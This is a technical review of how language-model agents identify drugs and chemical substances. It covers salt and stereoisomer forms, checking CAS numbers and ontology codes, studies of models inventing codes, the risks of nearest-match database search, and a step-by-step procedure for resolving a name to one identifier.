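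A model may be unable to use salts even when they are kept in the data. *CheMixHub* (2025) compared salts with other molecules using 200 standard numerical descriptions of structure, and concluded that most basic descriptions don't represent salts properly. Descriptions can also omit handedness. *Monroe* points out that a model given only the distances between atoms can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image.

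Developers can use training data to teach a model the distinctions it misses. *MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (2026) describes software that converts drawings of molecules to SMILES. Early versions recovered the bonds but often assigned the wrong configuration at stereocenters, so the team added a set of images rich in stereochemistry and showed the model 64,752 difficult molecules twice as often.

Tests can also score the form separately. *Debate, Not Voting* (2026), another study of software that reads drawings, sorts wrong answers by rule. An answer that matches the reference once the stereochemistry is removed counts as a stereochemistry error. If the largest piece matches the reference but the other pieces differ, it counts as a salt error. Most remaining mistakes count as skeleton errors.

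These rules would classify citalopram in place of escitalopram as a stereochemistry error, and metoprolol tartrate in place of metoprolol succinate as a salt error. They would probably misclassify phenytoin in place of phenytoin sodium as a wrong skeleton, because phenytoin carries a negative charge in the salt, so the largest pieces of the two structures are not identical. Anyone who adapts the rules for medicines should neutralize the charges before comparing the pieces, and keep a record of the original structures.

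### When the form has to be stated

An agent can decide how much detail it needs by asking whether swapping one form for another would change its answer or action.

| Task | What the agent needs to identify |
|---|---|
| Explain what a drug treats | Parent substance |
| Search for research on a drug | Parent substance, then check which form each study used |
| Check whether a patient is taking the same drug twice | Parent substance, with stereoisomers grouped together |
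| Calculate a mass for a solution | Exact salt and hydrate |
| Convert a dose from one product to another | Both forms, and what each label's strength refers to |
| Prescribe, order or dispense a medicine | Product, with its strength, dose form and release type |

Comparing drugs in more detail can make duplicates harder to catch. A patient who takes metoprolol tartrate from one doctor and metoprolol succinate from another is getting a double dose of the same drug, but a program that looks for duplicates by comparing exact forms would miss this. A program that compares RxNorm ingredients would miss a patient taking both citalopram and escitalopram.

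When the form matters and the request doesn't state it, the agent should look for a reliable source, such as the prescription record or the label on the bottle, rather than assume the most common form. Other details in the request can suggest the form, but they can be wrong. For example, "metoprolol 50 mg once a day" suggests the succinate, but it could also be a tartrate order with the wrong frequency. The agent can propose the succinate and ask the prescriber to confirm.

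The agent should also stop when the stated form conflicts with another detail. An order for 350 mg of conventional amphotericin B for a 70 kg patient states the form clearly, but the dose fits only a lipid-based product. The agent can't tell whether the name or the dose is wrong, and correcting either one without asking could harm the patient.

A chatbot can sometimes cover both possibilities. Asked how to make 100 mL of 0.1 M copper sulfate, it can answer 1.60 g if the bottle is labelled anhydrous and 2.50 g if it is labelled pentahydrate. An agent that controls a laboratory balance has to weigh out a single amount, so it has to identify which form is on the bench before it starts.

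## Checking CAS numbers and database identifiers that a model supplies

A CAS number on the label can show whether copper sulfate is the anhydrous powder or the pentahydrate, because the two forms have different numbers. A number that a language model gives from memory is much less reliable. It may belong to another substance or to none, and a chemist can't tell whether it's correct just by looking at it.

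### Why the model has to remember the number

A model can't infer a drug's CAS number, PubChem number or RxNorm code from its name, although it might infer the drug's class from an affix. To give one of these identifiers correctly, the model must either look it up or have memorized it from training data in which it appeared often enough with the name.

An InChIKey is computed from a compound's structure, but that doesn't help a model working without software. The computation uses a hash function, which turns even very similar inputs into unrelated outputs.

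### How the check digit works

According to CAS, a registry number has a first part of two to seven digits, a second part of two digits, and a single check digit. Wambaugh, in *CAS.checksum*, describes the test. Starting with the digit before the check digit and moving left, multiply the digits by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then add the results. The last digit of the sum should equal the check digit. For aspirin, 50-78-2:

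8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 42

The sum ends in 2, so the number passes. If someone types 50-77-2 by mistake, the sum is 41, and the number fails because it should end in 1.

Estradiol, a hormone used to treat symptoms of menopause, has the number 50-28-2. It differs from aspirin's number by one digit and also passes:

8 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 32

CAS Common Chemistry, a free database run by CAS, lists aspirin as 50-78-2. The supplier Fisher Scientific gives the number for estradiol on its page *CAS RN 50-28-2*.

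Changing a digit by *d* changes the sum by *d* times that digit's multiplier, so the test misses the error if this product is a multiple of 10. Replacing the 7 in aspirin's number with a 2 changes the sum by 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves the sum's last digit the same.

| Digit's multiplier | Errors that escape | Share of the nine possible wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | None | 0 of 9 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Off by exactly 5, such as 2 for 7 | 1 of 9 |
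| 5 | Off by 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 4 of 9 |
| None (the check digit) | None | 0 of 9 |

Aspirin's CAS number has five digits, so there are 45 ways to get one digit wrong. Only two of these errors, 50-28-2 and 00-78-2, pass the check-digit test, and the second can be ruled out because CAS numbers don't start with a zero. The test misses more single-digit errors in longer numbers, between 9% and 11%. Swapping two neighboring digits before the check digit changes the sum by the difference between them, so the test always catches the swap.

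The check-digit test rejects nine out of ten CAS numbers made up at random, because only one of the ten possible check digits fits the earlier digits. But if a model supplies another substance's real number, that number will always pass.

If a CAS number fails the check-digit test, an agent shouldn't ask the model to repair it. Aspirin's number is 50-78-2. If the model supplied 50-77-2, it could change the last digit to get 50-77-1, which passes the test but still isn't aspirin's number.

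### What can be wrong with a number

| Problem | Wanted | Model's number | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Aspirin | 50-78-3 | Checking the format and check digit |
| Well formed but unassigned | Aspirin | 9999999-99-5 | Searching the full CAS registry |
| Belongs to another substance | Aspirin | 50-28-2 | Comparing the record with the original request |
| Belongs to another form | Copper sulfate pentahydrate | 7758-98-7 (anhydrous) | Comparing the record with the exact form requested |

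The number in the second row passes the check-digit test but is almost certainly unassigned, because CAS assigns numbers roughly in order and is still far from the end of the range.

A number that a model invents can also belong to a real substance. The format allows just under a billion numbers with a correct check digit, and CAS has registered more than 300 million substances, so a random number that passes the check-digit test has about a 30% chance of being registered. The chance is probably higher for short numbers, which CAS assigned first. Finding a record for a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is right. The agent has to open the record and compare it with what the user asked for.

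A missing record can also be misleading. Jacobs, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, report that the free database covered nearly 500,000 substances, about 0.2% of the more than 250 million in the full registry. The selection favors common chemicals, so a missing entry is a warning sign for a well-known drug, but an unusual reagent may not be included.

Other free websites list many more CAS numbers, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that these usually don't come directly from CAS and can have serious errors. *EPA's DSSTox database*, a history of a US government chemical database, reports that structures and identifiers often conflict in public sources and that such errors spread quickly online. A model can therefore reproduce a website's number exactly and still be wrong, and a second website that lists the same number may have copied the same mistake.

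Some CAS numbers are out of date because CAS has replaced them. This can happen when CAS registers a product known only by its trade name, then learns that it is identical to a substance already in the registry. CAS Common Chemistry lists replaced numbers alongside the current one, so an agent can update an old number instead of rejecting it.

Comparing records can also raise false alarms. For one estradiol product, Fisher Scientific gives an InChIKey that specifies the arrangement of atoms in space and a SMILES string that leaves it out. A program that computed a key from that string would get a different second block and report a mismatch, even though the CAS number is right. The same page lists under the same CAS number a second estradiol product that contains about 3% water, so someone weighing it out would also need to check the label.

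PubChem and RxNorm codes have no check digit, and almost any whole number looks plausible. The two kinds of code are also easy to mistake for each other. If a program reads aspirin's RxNorm code, 1191, as a PubChem number, it will open the record of a different compound or find nothing. A system should store the database name with each code.

### Tests with gene, anatomy and disease codes

Most of the evidence on how well models recall codes comes from parts of biomedicine other than drugs and laboratory chemicals. The studies below tested codes for gene functions, parts of the body, diseases and symptoms. As with CAS numbers, readers can't tell what most of these codes stand for by looking at them.

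Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave four models the name of a concept and asked for its code. GPT-4 did best. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Code system | GPT-4's answers that were right | Wrong answers that were invented codes | Right answers after removing invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology (gene functions) | 12.7% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
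| Uberon (anatomy) | 1.3% | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| ICD-10 (diseases) | 37.5% | 30.2% | 46.2% |
| Wikidata (general knowledge) | 0.7% | 15.1% | 0.9% |

Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes for other things. A program that checked only whether each code existed would have removed fewer than half of the errors in every system.

Few of the mistakes looked like typing errors. GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes were an average of 3.8 edits from the right ones, but they often belonged to concepts with similar names. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across the two, which gives 0.5 for "heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis". GPT-4's wrong answers averaged 0.34 for the Gene Ontology, but less than 0.04 in the other three systems. The study can't show whether models make the same kind of mistake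 with drugs, but if they do, they might give prednisone's CAS number for prednisolone.

GPT-4 also reused codes, giving only 12,308 different ones for 42,854 Gene Ontology terms. This suggests checking a model's list of chemicals for repeated CAS numbers. If two different substances share a number, at least one of the entries is wrong.

Accuracy was higher for concepts whose name and code appeared together on more web pages. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. These figures compare averages for 50 groups of concepts, so the correlation would be weaker for individual concepts. Bombieri and colleagues also found that when models were asked repeatedly or in different languages, their answers were more consistent for common concepts. An agent could therefore ask a model for a number several times and treat disagreement as a warning, though the model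 can also repeat the same wrong number.

### Knowing the name without knowing the code

A model may describe something in detail and still be unable to give its correct code. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms for symptoms and other traits, and 4,023 terms for parts of cells.

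| | Symptoms and traits | Parts of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Average appearances of the name in a large archive of medical articles | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of the code in the same archive | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Codes GPT-4o got right | 8.8% | 17.8% |

The names of symptoms and traits appeared about eight times as often as those of cell parts, but GPT-4o gave the correct codes for them only half as often. The best predictors of success were how often the code appeared in articles and how often researchers had used the term to label a disease or protein. The length of the name and its place in the classification mattered much less. For terms that no one had used as a label, GPT-4o gave the right code at most 0.4% of the time. Such terms made up 40% of the symptom terms and 54% of the cell-part terms.

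A model may be more likely to give the correct CAS number for a common reagent, which suppliers print beside its name on many web pages, than for a drug that doctors discuss often but seldom identify by number. A good answer about what a drug does is therefore little reason to trust the CAS number that comes with it.

More training doesn't easily solve the problem. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 name-code pairs from each of three coding systems. Two of the systems, for symptoms and cell parts, use arbitrary codes. The third uses gene symbols, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53", which give a clue to the name.

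The model learned many of the cell codes it trained on but few of the symptom codes. Training hardly helped it with other cell codes. Gene symbols were the only identifiers for which it improved on pairs it hadn't trained on, by 13.9%. CAS numbers are arbitrary, like the cell and symptom codes, so training a model on a thousand of them probably wouldn't help it with others.

The study also gave models codes and asked for the matching terms. GPT-4o gave the right code for 35.6% of the cell terms, but the right term for only 18.4% of the codes. (The 35.6% is higher than in the earlier study because the researchers chose a more even mix of common and rare codes.) For symptoms, it gave the right code for 8.8% of the terms and the right term for 0.2% of the codes. Asking a model which substance a CAS number belongs to is therefore probably a poor way to check the number.

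### Newer models still invent codes

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on SNOMED CT, a large system of codes for medical records. The models had to give a code for each marked phrase in hospital discharge summaries. The study left out medicines.

| Model | Right code | Real code, but wrong | No such code |
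|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

These models also gave real but incorrect codes much more often than invented ones. The researchers work for a company that sells medical coding software, and that software produced most of the reference answers, so some codes marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives. This doesn't affect the last column, because anyone can look up whether a code exists.

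SNOMED codes also have a check digit, though it is calculated differently. The paper's tables imply that nearly all the distinct invented codes were malformed, mostly because the check digit was wrong, but its conclusion puts the malformed share at about a third. If the tables are right, a simple program could remove most of the invented codes, but it would miss all the real codes attached to the wrong phrase.

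GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a different system used mainly for laboratory tests. For the blood measurement MCV, it once gave a LOINC code for MCV and another time gave one for tumor size. Many of the invented codes were for short blood test abbreviations. Between 3% and 5% of the distinct codes were out of date.

Models invented codes for common conditions almost as often as for rare ones. The correlation between how often a concept appeared in discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it was −0.04. This fits the finding of Hier and colleagues that frequent exposure to a name doesn't teach a model its code, since doctors seldom write SNOMED codes in their notes.

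The models invented codes slightly less often when they could choose which phrases to code. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 10.9%, compared with 13.6% when it had to code every phrase. An order form that requires a CAS number could similarly push a model to make one up, so the field should be optional.

Models nearly stopped inventing codes when they were given a list to choose from. When Born and colleagues supplied the five closest entries from a search, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, most of 33 models also invented almost no codes when they had search results. But the models seldom declined to choose, and some selected a code even for an unintelligible phrase.

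### Little direct evidence for drugs and chemicals

A brief literature search found no study that measured how often models invent or mismatch CAS numbers or PubChem compound numbers.

The nearest evidence on InChIKeys comes from tests by Runcie and colleagues, in which GPT-5-mini failed to write correct InChI strings. But a model might still have memorized the InChIKeys of common drugs, which those tests didn't measure.

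The evidence on RxNorm is weak. *Novel Development of LLM Driven mCODE Data Model* (2024) describes a system that converts cancer patients' records into a standard format, and reports that it predicted about 84% of RxNorm codes correctly. The figure comes from the system's developers and doesn't separate invented codes from codes for other medicines. The difference matters because a pharmacy's software will reject a code that doesn't exist but may fill an order for the wrong drug.

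*Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (2024) used several kinds of medical code, including the National Drug Codes that identify medicines sold in the United States. In one experiment, models had to pick out the real codes from a list that also contained fakes, such as a disease code without its decimal point. According to *Large language models as medical code selectors*, this research found that models couldn't distinguish real codes from fake ones. The result doesn't show whether models can supply the right code for a drug, which is a different task from recognizing a fake.

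Researchers could measure the problem directly and fairly easily by asking models for the CAS numbers of several thousand drugs and reagents, then sorting the wrong answers into the four groups in the table of CAS number errors. They would need access to the full registry to tell an unassigned number from an assigned number missing from a free database.

### Copying a number from a document

An agent can copy a CAS number from a safety data sheet instead of recalling it. Manufacturers usually print the numbers on these sheets, which describe a product's ingredients, hazards and safe handling. Models also make mistakes when copying, though it should be easier than recall.

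Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, had four models fill in 235 fields from each of ten safety data sheets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, getting 84% of the fields right. It missed 14% of the information on the sheets and filled in 11% of the fields that should have been empty, compared with 28% for Llama 3.1 70B given the same instructions.

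The study reports more than 50,000 extracted fields, but they came from processing the same ten sheets in 21 different ways. The models are also old, and current ones would probably do better. More importantly, the study does not score CAS numbers separately. They might be easier to copy than a long paragraph of first-aid advice, but they often appear in crowded tables beside concentrations and other codes.

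Models did better when software first extracted the text from the PDF. Gemini's average accuracy was 82% with extracted text and 73% when it read the PDF directly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference was only two percentage points.

Numbers that a model copies from a sheet are easier to check than numbers it recalls from training, because the source is available. A program can search the sheet's text for the exact number and reject the model's answer if it isn't there. This catches any made-up number unless it happens to appear on the sheet.

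Checking that a CAS number appears in the source document and passes the check-digit test doesn't catch a number copied from the wrong row. A safety data sheet for dilute sulfuric acid, for example, may list the acid as 7664-93-9 and water as 7732-18-5. If the model swaps them, both numbers still pass both checks. The program also has to check that the model matched each number with the ingredient named in the same row.

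If the sheet is a scan, the text itself may be wrong. *How to crack a SMILES*, which describes software for finding chemical structures, lists misread characters as one source of bad identifiers. The check digit is useful here because it catches most single-digit errors. But 3 and 8 look alike and differ by exactly 5, so the test misses that mistake wherever the multiplier is even. For example, if the scanning software reads the 3 in water's number as an 8, the result is 7782-18-5, which passes:

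8 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 4 + 7 × 5 + 7 × 6 = 125

Even a correctly copied CAS number may not be enough to order the right product. The number 7664-93-9 identifies sulfuric acid at any concentration, so an agent that searches a catalog by that number alone could order the concentrated acid when the chemist wanted the dilute solution.

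## Searching a database by name without accepting the nearest wrong entry

A search for a CAS number returns the record with that number or nothing. A search by name usually allows for misspellings and synonyms by returning the closest entry, even when the substance isn't in the database. If a clinic's catalog lists prednisolone but not prednisone, an agent that searches for prednisone may get prednisolone and order it.

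Swapping prednisone and prednisolone is often harmless, because the liver turns prednisone into prednisolone and doctors treat equal doses as roughly equivalent. But cycloserine and cyclosporine are just as close in spelling, and confusing them can do serious harm.

### How each kind of search treats a name

An exact search looks for an entry identical to the query, usually ignoring capitalization and stray spaces. It fails if the user mistypes the name, and it misses a synonym unless the record lists it.

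A fuzzy search compares the query's spelling with every name in the database, for example by edit similarity, and ranks the results.

A keyword search looks for records that share words with the query and gives rare words more weight. A simple version is:

weight of a word = log(number of records ÷ number of records that contain the word)

In the query "prednisone 5 mg tablet", the drug's name should count most. But if no record contains "prednisone", the ranking depends only on "5", "mg" and "tablet", so the top result could be a 5 mg tablet of any drug. Requiring every word to match prevents this, but then a single typing error leaves the user with no results.

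*Standardizing adverse drug event reporting data* reports a partial match by a program called MedEx. Given "ADONA (carbazocrome sodium sulfonate)", a drug from Italy and Japan that RxNorm doesn't cover, MedEx recognized only one word and recorded the drug as sodium.

An embedding search returns the entry whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Fuzzy and embedding searches therefore choose a result in the same way:

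result = the entry *e* with the highest similarity(query, *e*)

Unless the database is empty, this formula always returns the highest-scoring entry, even when the correct one is absent. The program therefore needs a separate rule for rejecting a poor match.

The table shows what each search would probably return from a catalog that holds prednisolone but not prednisone. Orapred is a brand of prednisolone.

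| Search | "prednisone" | "prednisilone" (typo) | "Orapred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | No match | Prednisolone | Prednisolone |
| Exact, with synonyms | No match | No match | Prednisolone |
| Fuzzy | Prednisolone | Prednisolone | Whichever name looks closest |
| Keyword | No match | No match | Prednisolone, if the record lists the brand |
| Embedding | Prednisolone | Probably prednisolone | Probably prednisolone |

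### Why a threshold can't separate a typo from another drug

Rejecting search results below a minimum score does not reliably separate right matches from wrong ones, because a misspelled name can score lower against the right drug than a correctly spelled name scores against the wrong one.

| Query | Entry | Same drug? | Edits | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prednisone | prednisolone | No | 2 | 1 − 2/12 = 0.83 |
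| prednisnoe | prednisone | Yes, misspelled | 2 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts both results, and one of 0.85 rejects both. Any threshold low enough to accept the typo also accepts the wrong drug.

Counting a swap of two neighboring letters as one edit can solve this particular case, because "prednisnoe" then scores 0.90 and a threshold of 0.85 works. But "prednezone", with two wrong letters, still scores 0.80, below that threshold. The letter-pair score makes the problem worse because it gives the wrong drug 0.90 and "prednisnoe" 0.67.

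The best threshold also varies between drugs. *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs* tested different limits on the number of edits when searching Portuguese medical records for misspelled drug names. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Drug | Up to 1 edit | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol | 0.310 | 0.819 | 0.945 | 0.955 |
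| Loratadine | 0.774 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| Prednisone | 0.730 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.956 |

For prednisone (*prednisona* in Portuguese), a limit of three edits gave the best score. That limit also accepts *prednisolona*, the Portuguese name for prednisolone, which is two edits from *prednisona*. The records contained 42 words similar to *prednisona*, so accepting one wrong word would hardly lower the score, even if many patients took prednisolone.

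### Why embeddings place related drugs close together

Embeddings reflect how people use a name, so they can connect a brand with its ingredient, but they also place related substances close together. *ChemPile* (2025) compared 5,000 pairs of molecules and found that the similarity of their structures correlated at 0.72 with the similarity of their IUPAC names' embeddings. In *ReadMOF* (2026), a search using the embedded names of metal-organic frameworks (porous crystalline materials) returned some frameworks that contained a different metal from the query.

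The way developers train these models may contribute. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues trained theirs to match each question with its own passage instead of the others in a batch of 16,384 pairs. Few of the other passages would have been about a closely related substance, so the model could usually succeed by recognizing the general topic. The team also tried training it on passages chosen to be hard to tell apart, but the results were worse, perhaps because software had chosen them.

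The trained model was better than the original model at finding compounds by what they do, improving on it for 435 of 518 roles when given questions such as "Which compounds act as [role]?" This result doesn't show that it can find one particular drug.

According to the review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), embedding models often identify the right type of thing but choose the wrong member of that type, especially when the right one is rare.

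A chatbot that answers from retrieved passages can then attach one drug's facts to another drug's name. Suppose its library covers diazepam but not lorazepam:

1. A user asks for the usual dose of lorazepam for anxiety.
2. The search returns the closest passage, which comes from a diazepam leaflet. It reads "The usual adult dose is 2 to 10 mg, two to four times a day."
3. The drug's name was in the leaflet's heading, which the software cut off when it divided the text into passages.
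4. The model answers that the usual dose of lorazepam is 2 to 10 mg, two to four times a day, and cites the passage.

The upper end of that range is 40 mg a day, four times the maximum on the US lorazepam label. The citation makes the answer look well supported, and anyone who checks the cited passage will find the same numbers.

### How often the nearest entry is wrong

A brief literature search found no study that tested embedding search on pairs of look-alike drug names. The closest evidence comes from work on matching medical terms to standard codes.

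*Biomedical Text Normalization through Generative Modeling* tested embedding models on synonyms for entries in SNOMED CT. The nearest entry was wrong for 24% to 35% of the synonyms, depending on the model.

Results can be much worse when the right entry is missing. *Exploring Partial Knowledge Base Inference in Biomedical Entity Linking* (Yuan, Lu and Yuan, 2023) tested this on 1,500 research abstracts that mention drugs, other chemicals and diseases. One system in the study marked each term and linked it to the nearest entry in a medical vocabulary. With the full vocabulary, 72% of its links were right. When the search was limited to a list of diseases, only 29% were right, because the system kept marking chemicals and linking them to diseases. It still found 68% of the correct links, down from 75%, so a test that counted only the correct links found would have missed most of the problem.

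The precision of EntQA, another system in the study, fell only from 84% with the full vocabulary to 82% with the disease list. EntQA retrieves possible entries first and then looks for words in the text that refer to each one, so an entry that the text doesn't mention is easier to reject. These are older models, but a nearest-neighbour search with no rejection rule will still return a wrong entry when the right one is missing, however good its embeddings are.

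Giving a language model a list of nearest entries doesn't solve this problem either. In the SNOMED tests by Born and colleagues, choosing from the five closest entries almost eliminated invented codes, but only 16% to 20% of the links were right. One likely reason is that the right code was often not among the five. Born and colleagues report a precision of 68% to 72% for the same models without a search, but this is hard to reconcile with the 30% to 45% of codes the models got right when the phrases were already marked, so it's unclear how much the search lowered precision.

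Drug names have produced better results. In *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada*, Chalabianloo, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tried to match 46,585 names from reports of side effects to RxNorm. Their program accepted the top result from RxNorm's approximate search without further checks. It matched 94.5% of the names, and two pharmacists judged about 98% of a sample of 101 matches correct. At that rate, about 870 of the matched names would be wrong, but because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 240 to 3,050.

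In a later test, Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *RxMap*, ran what appears to be the same program on 22,624 medicine names from a US survey, and only 24% of its codes were right. They attribute the low score to how the program handles products with several ingredients. They also required the exact code, while the pharmacists in the earlier test only had to judge whether two names meant the same medicine.

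Korpela and colleagues built a system that combines RxNorm's approximate search with a language model that reads the original text and lists the ingredients. If the two agree, the system marks the match as high confidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 0.966 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.859 for its RxNorm search alone. Each name took about 3.7 seconds and cost $0.0002. The system's errors included choosing the wrong salt of a drug.

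At least one of the study's sample reference answers appears to confuse two drug names. It lists "DIPHEN-ATROP" as diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, with atropine. The name almost certainly means diphenoxylate with atropine, a standard treatment for diarrhea, so a system that gave the right drug would have been marked wrong.

Combining keyword and embedding search is common because their weaknesses differ. When *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) replaced terms in a test collection with synonyms, a standard keyword search's score fell by more than 89% and an embedding model's by 38.9%. *CDE-Mapper* (2025), a system for coding clinical data, uses a keyword-style search for standard names and biomedical embeddings for other descriptions. A combined search is more likely to find the right entry, but it still returns other entries when the right one isn't in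 the database.

### ChatGPT and PubChem

An agent can also let the database's own software do the search. Sze and Hassoun (2025), in *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks*, compared this approach with asking ChatGPT-4o to find the answer itself. They took eight tasks from Kim's guide to PubChem, such as finding compounds similar to losartan, and first did them by hand on PubChem's website to get reference answers.

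ChatGPT-4o could search the web, and the researchers told it to use only PubChem, but it also used other sources, including Wikipedia. It didn't give a complete, correct answer for any task. Three answers were partly right, including one that listed seven of the 14 drugs that act on a particular gene. Four were wrong, and for the remaining task it told the user to visit PubChem. More detailed instructions didn't improve the results, and for that remaining task they led it to make up data.

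In the losartan tasks, ChatGPT-4o took "losartan" to include losartan sodium. When asked for compounds with a similar two-dimensional structure, it named candesartan and irbesartan, which belong to the same drug class but weren't in PubChem's results. Its answer was still wrong when the researchers specified losartan alone. In the three-dimensional version, none of its suggestions was among PubChem's 28 results, and it gave the wrong PubChem numbers for candesartan and olmesartan.

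The researchers then asked ChatGPT-4o to write web links that would run the searches on PubChem. It wrote correct links for three of the five tasks they considered possible this way (one passage in the paper says four). Some needed several steps, which the researchers had to run by hand.

Eight tasks with one model are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer agents can run such queries themselves. Using the database's own search should still help, because PubChem then computes the results and the model only has to write the request, though that request must identify the right substance.

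### Allowing a search to find nothing

A system should try an exact match against names and synonyms before any approximate search. In *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026), a program used fixed patterns to sort 1,691 drug entries from hospital records. Its matches were almost always correct, but it missed every unlisted synonym.

The main drawback is having to keep the list of synonyms up to date. Acetylsalicylic acid alone appeared in 149 different spellings and wordings in the Canadian reports. Rare names are the hardest to cover. *Aioli*, a program that matches names in the FDA's side-effect reports to RxNorm, handled 94.1% of all drug records but only 80.3% of the distinct ones. It found no match for "cardiazem", a misspelling of the brand Cardizem. A missed match like this is inconvenient, but a person can correct the spelling, and nobody receives the wrong drug.

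The prednisone problem becomes much easier if the system searches a larger list of drugs before the clinic's catalog. Yuan and colleagues propose a similar method, which searches the larger vocabulary and then removes results that aren't in the smaller one. RxNorm lists both prednisone and prednisolone, so "prednisone" matches exactly, and the system can report that the clinic doesn't stock it. "Prednisnoe" has no exact match, but it is closer to prednisone (0.80) than to prednisolone (0.75), so the system can ask whether the user meant prednisone. The larger list takes more storage and has gaps of its own, as the Adona case shows.

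A search that returns several candidates is less likely to miss the right one. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, takes 30 candidates from an embedding search and 30 from a search for shared letter sequences, then ranks the combined list. The drawback is that a person or program then has to choose among the candidates, and "none of these" should be an option. In *AskGLP1* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose one of the ten nearest standard terms, or none, for each side effect that patients described. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 choices, but they saw the same ten terms, so the test couldn't measure how often the search had missed the right one.

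Some systems require a minimum margin between the best candidate's score and the next best. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) used such a rule to match names in historical documents and got the best results of the systems it compared. With drug names, though, a required margin of 0.10 can reject the right drug and accept the wrong one. In the complete list, the margin for "prednisnoe" is only 0.05, so the rule rejects prednisone. In the catalog without prednisone, a search for "prednisone" scores 0.83 against prednisolone. If the next closest entry is methylprednisolone, at 0.56, the margin is 0.27 and the rule accepts prednisolone. A small margin is still a good reason to ask the user, but the drug may be missing from the catalog even when the margin is large.

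For embedding searches, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) suggests measuring how similar the top results are to each other. If they are very similar, as drugs of one class would be, the system switches to exact matching. This takes little extra computation but again requires a threshold.

Developers can set these thresholds properly only if their tests include queries with no correct match in the database. Many test collections have no such queries, so always accepting the best match doesn't lower a system's score. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) acknowledges this limitation in its own data. Dasanaike's tests include a version in which the correct record is missing for one query in five. A developer could do the same with a drug catalog by removing prednisone, searching for it, and checking whether the system reports it missing or offers prednisolone.

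Before an agent uses a result, a program should check that the record contains the name the user asked for. It should compare whole names, because "prednisolone" also appears inside "methylprednisolone". It should search only the name and synonym fields, because the description of prednisolone may mention prednisone. For retrieved passages, the software needs to keep the drug name from the heading with each passage, so that it can reject a passage about diazepam when the question is about lorazepam. The check will reject some correct results because the record lacks a synonym, and a person will have to review those.

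## Resolving a name to one identifier before an agent acts

A database record can include the exact name a user gave and still be the wrong record. Some databases list "AMP" as a synonym of the antibiotic ampicillin, but biochemists use the same letters for adenosine monophosphate, a molecule found in every living cell. "Sodium citrate" correctly describes at least four products a laboratory can buy. Before an agent orders, weighs or dispenses anything, it has to match the name to one identifier or find out that it can't.

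### The procedure

1. Keep the user's wording. The agent stores the request exactly as written, and a program sends that text to the search instead of the model's version of it.
2. Query an authoritative source. For a medicine this is usually RxNorm, and for a reagent it is CAS Common Chemistry or PubChem.
3. List the candidates. The list includes every record with a matching name or synonym, even if the database suggests one of them as the best match.
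4. Settle the form. The agent looks for whatever details the task requires, such as the salt, hydrate or release type.
5. Compare a second identifier from an independent source, such as the CAS number on the laboratory's old bottle.
6. Check the purpose. The substance should fit the use, dose or recipe in the request.
7. Confirm. If more than one candidate remains, or two details conflict, the agent asks the user.
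8. Pass on the identifier. Later tools receive it instead of the name, and the agent keeps the original wording and the source with it.

Separate studies support some of these steps, but no one seems to have tested the whole sequence.

Evidence for the last step comes from software that reads chemical drawings. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes ChemEAGLE, which extracts reactions from figures in papers and patents. Specialist programs read each molecule and give it a number. The language model refers to the molecules by number, and a program copies their structures, so the model rarely has to write a structure itself. In tests with three models, 91% to 98% of the copied structures were correct, compared with 70% to 82% of those the models wrote.

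The models may have had to write the harder structures, which would explain part of this gap. But two general-purpose coding agents with the same tools also did much worse than ChemEAGLE. The better one scored 47.7% on a combined measure of precision and recall, while ChemEAGLE scored at least 77.8% with the same models. The coding agents wrote or edited 71% to 79% of their incorrect reactants and products instead of copying them from a tool.

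An ordering agent could work the same way. The model would choose "candidate 2", and a program would copy that candidate's CAS number into the order. Because the model wouldn't write the number itself, it couldn't supply one from memory or miscopy it.

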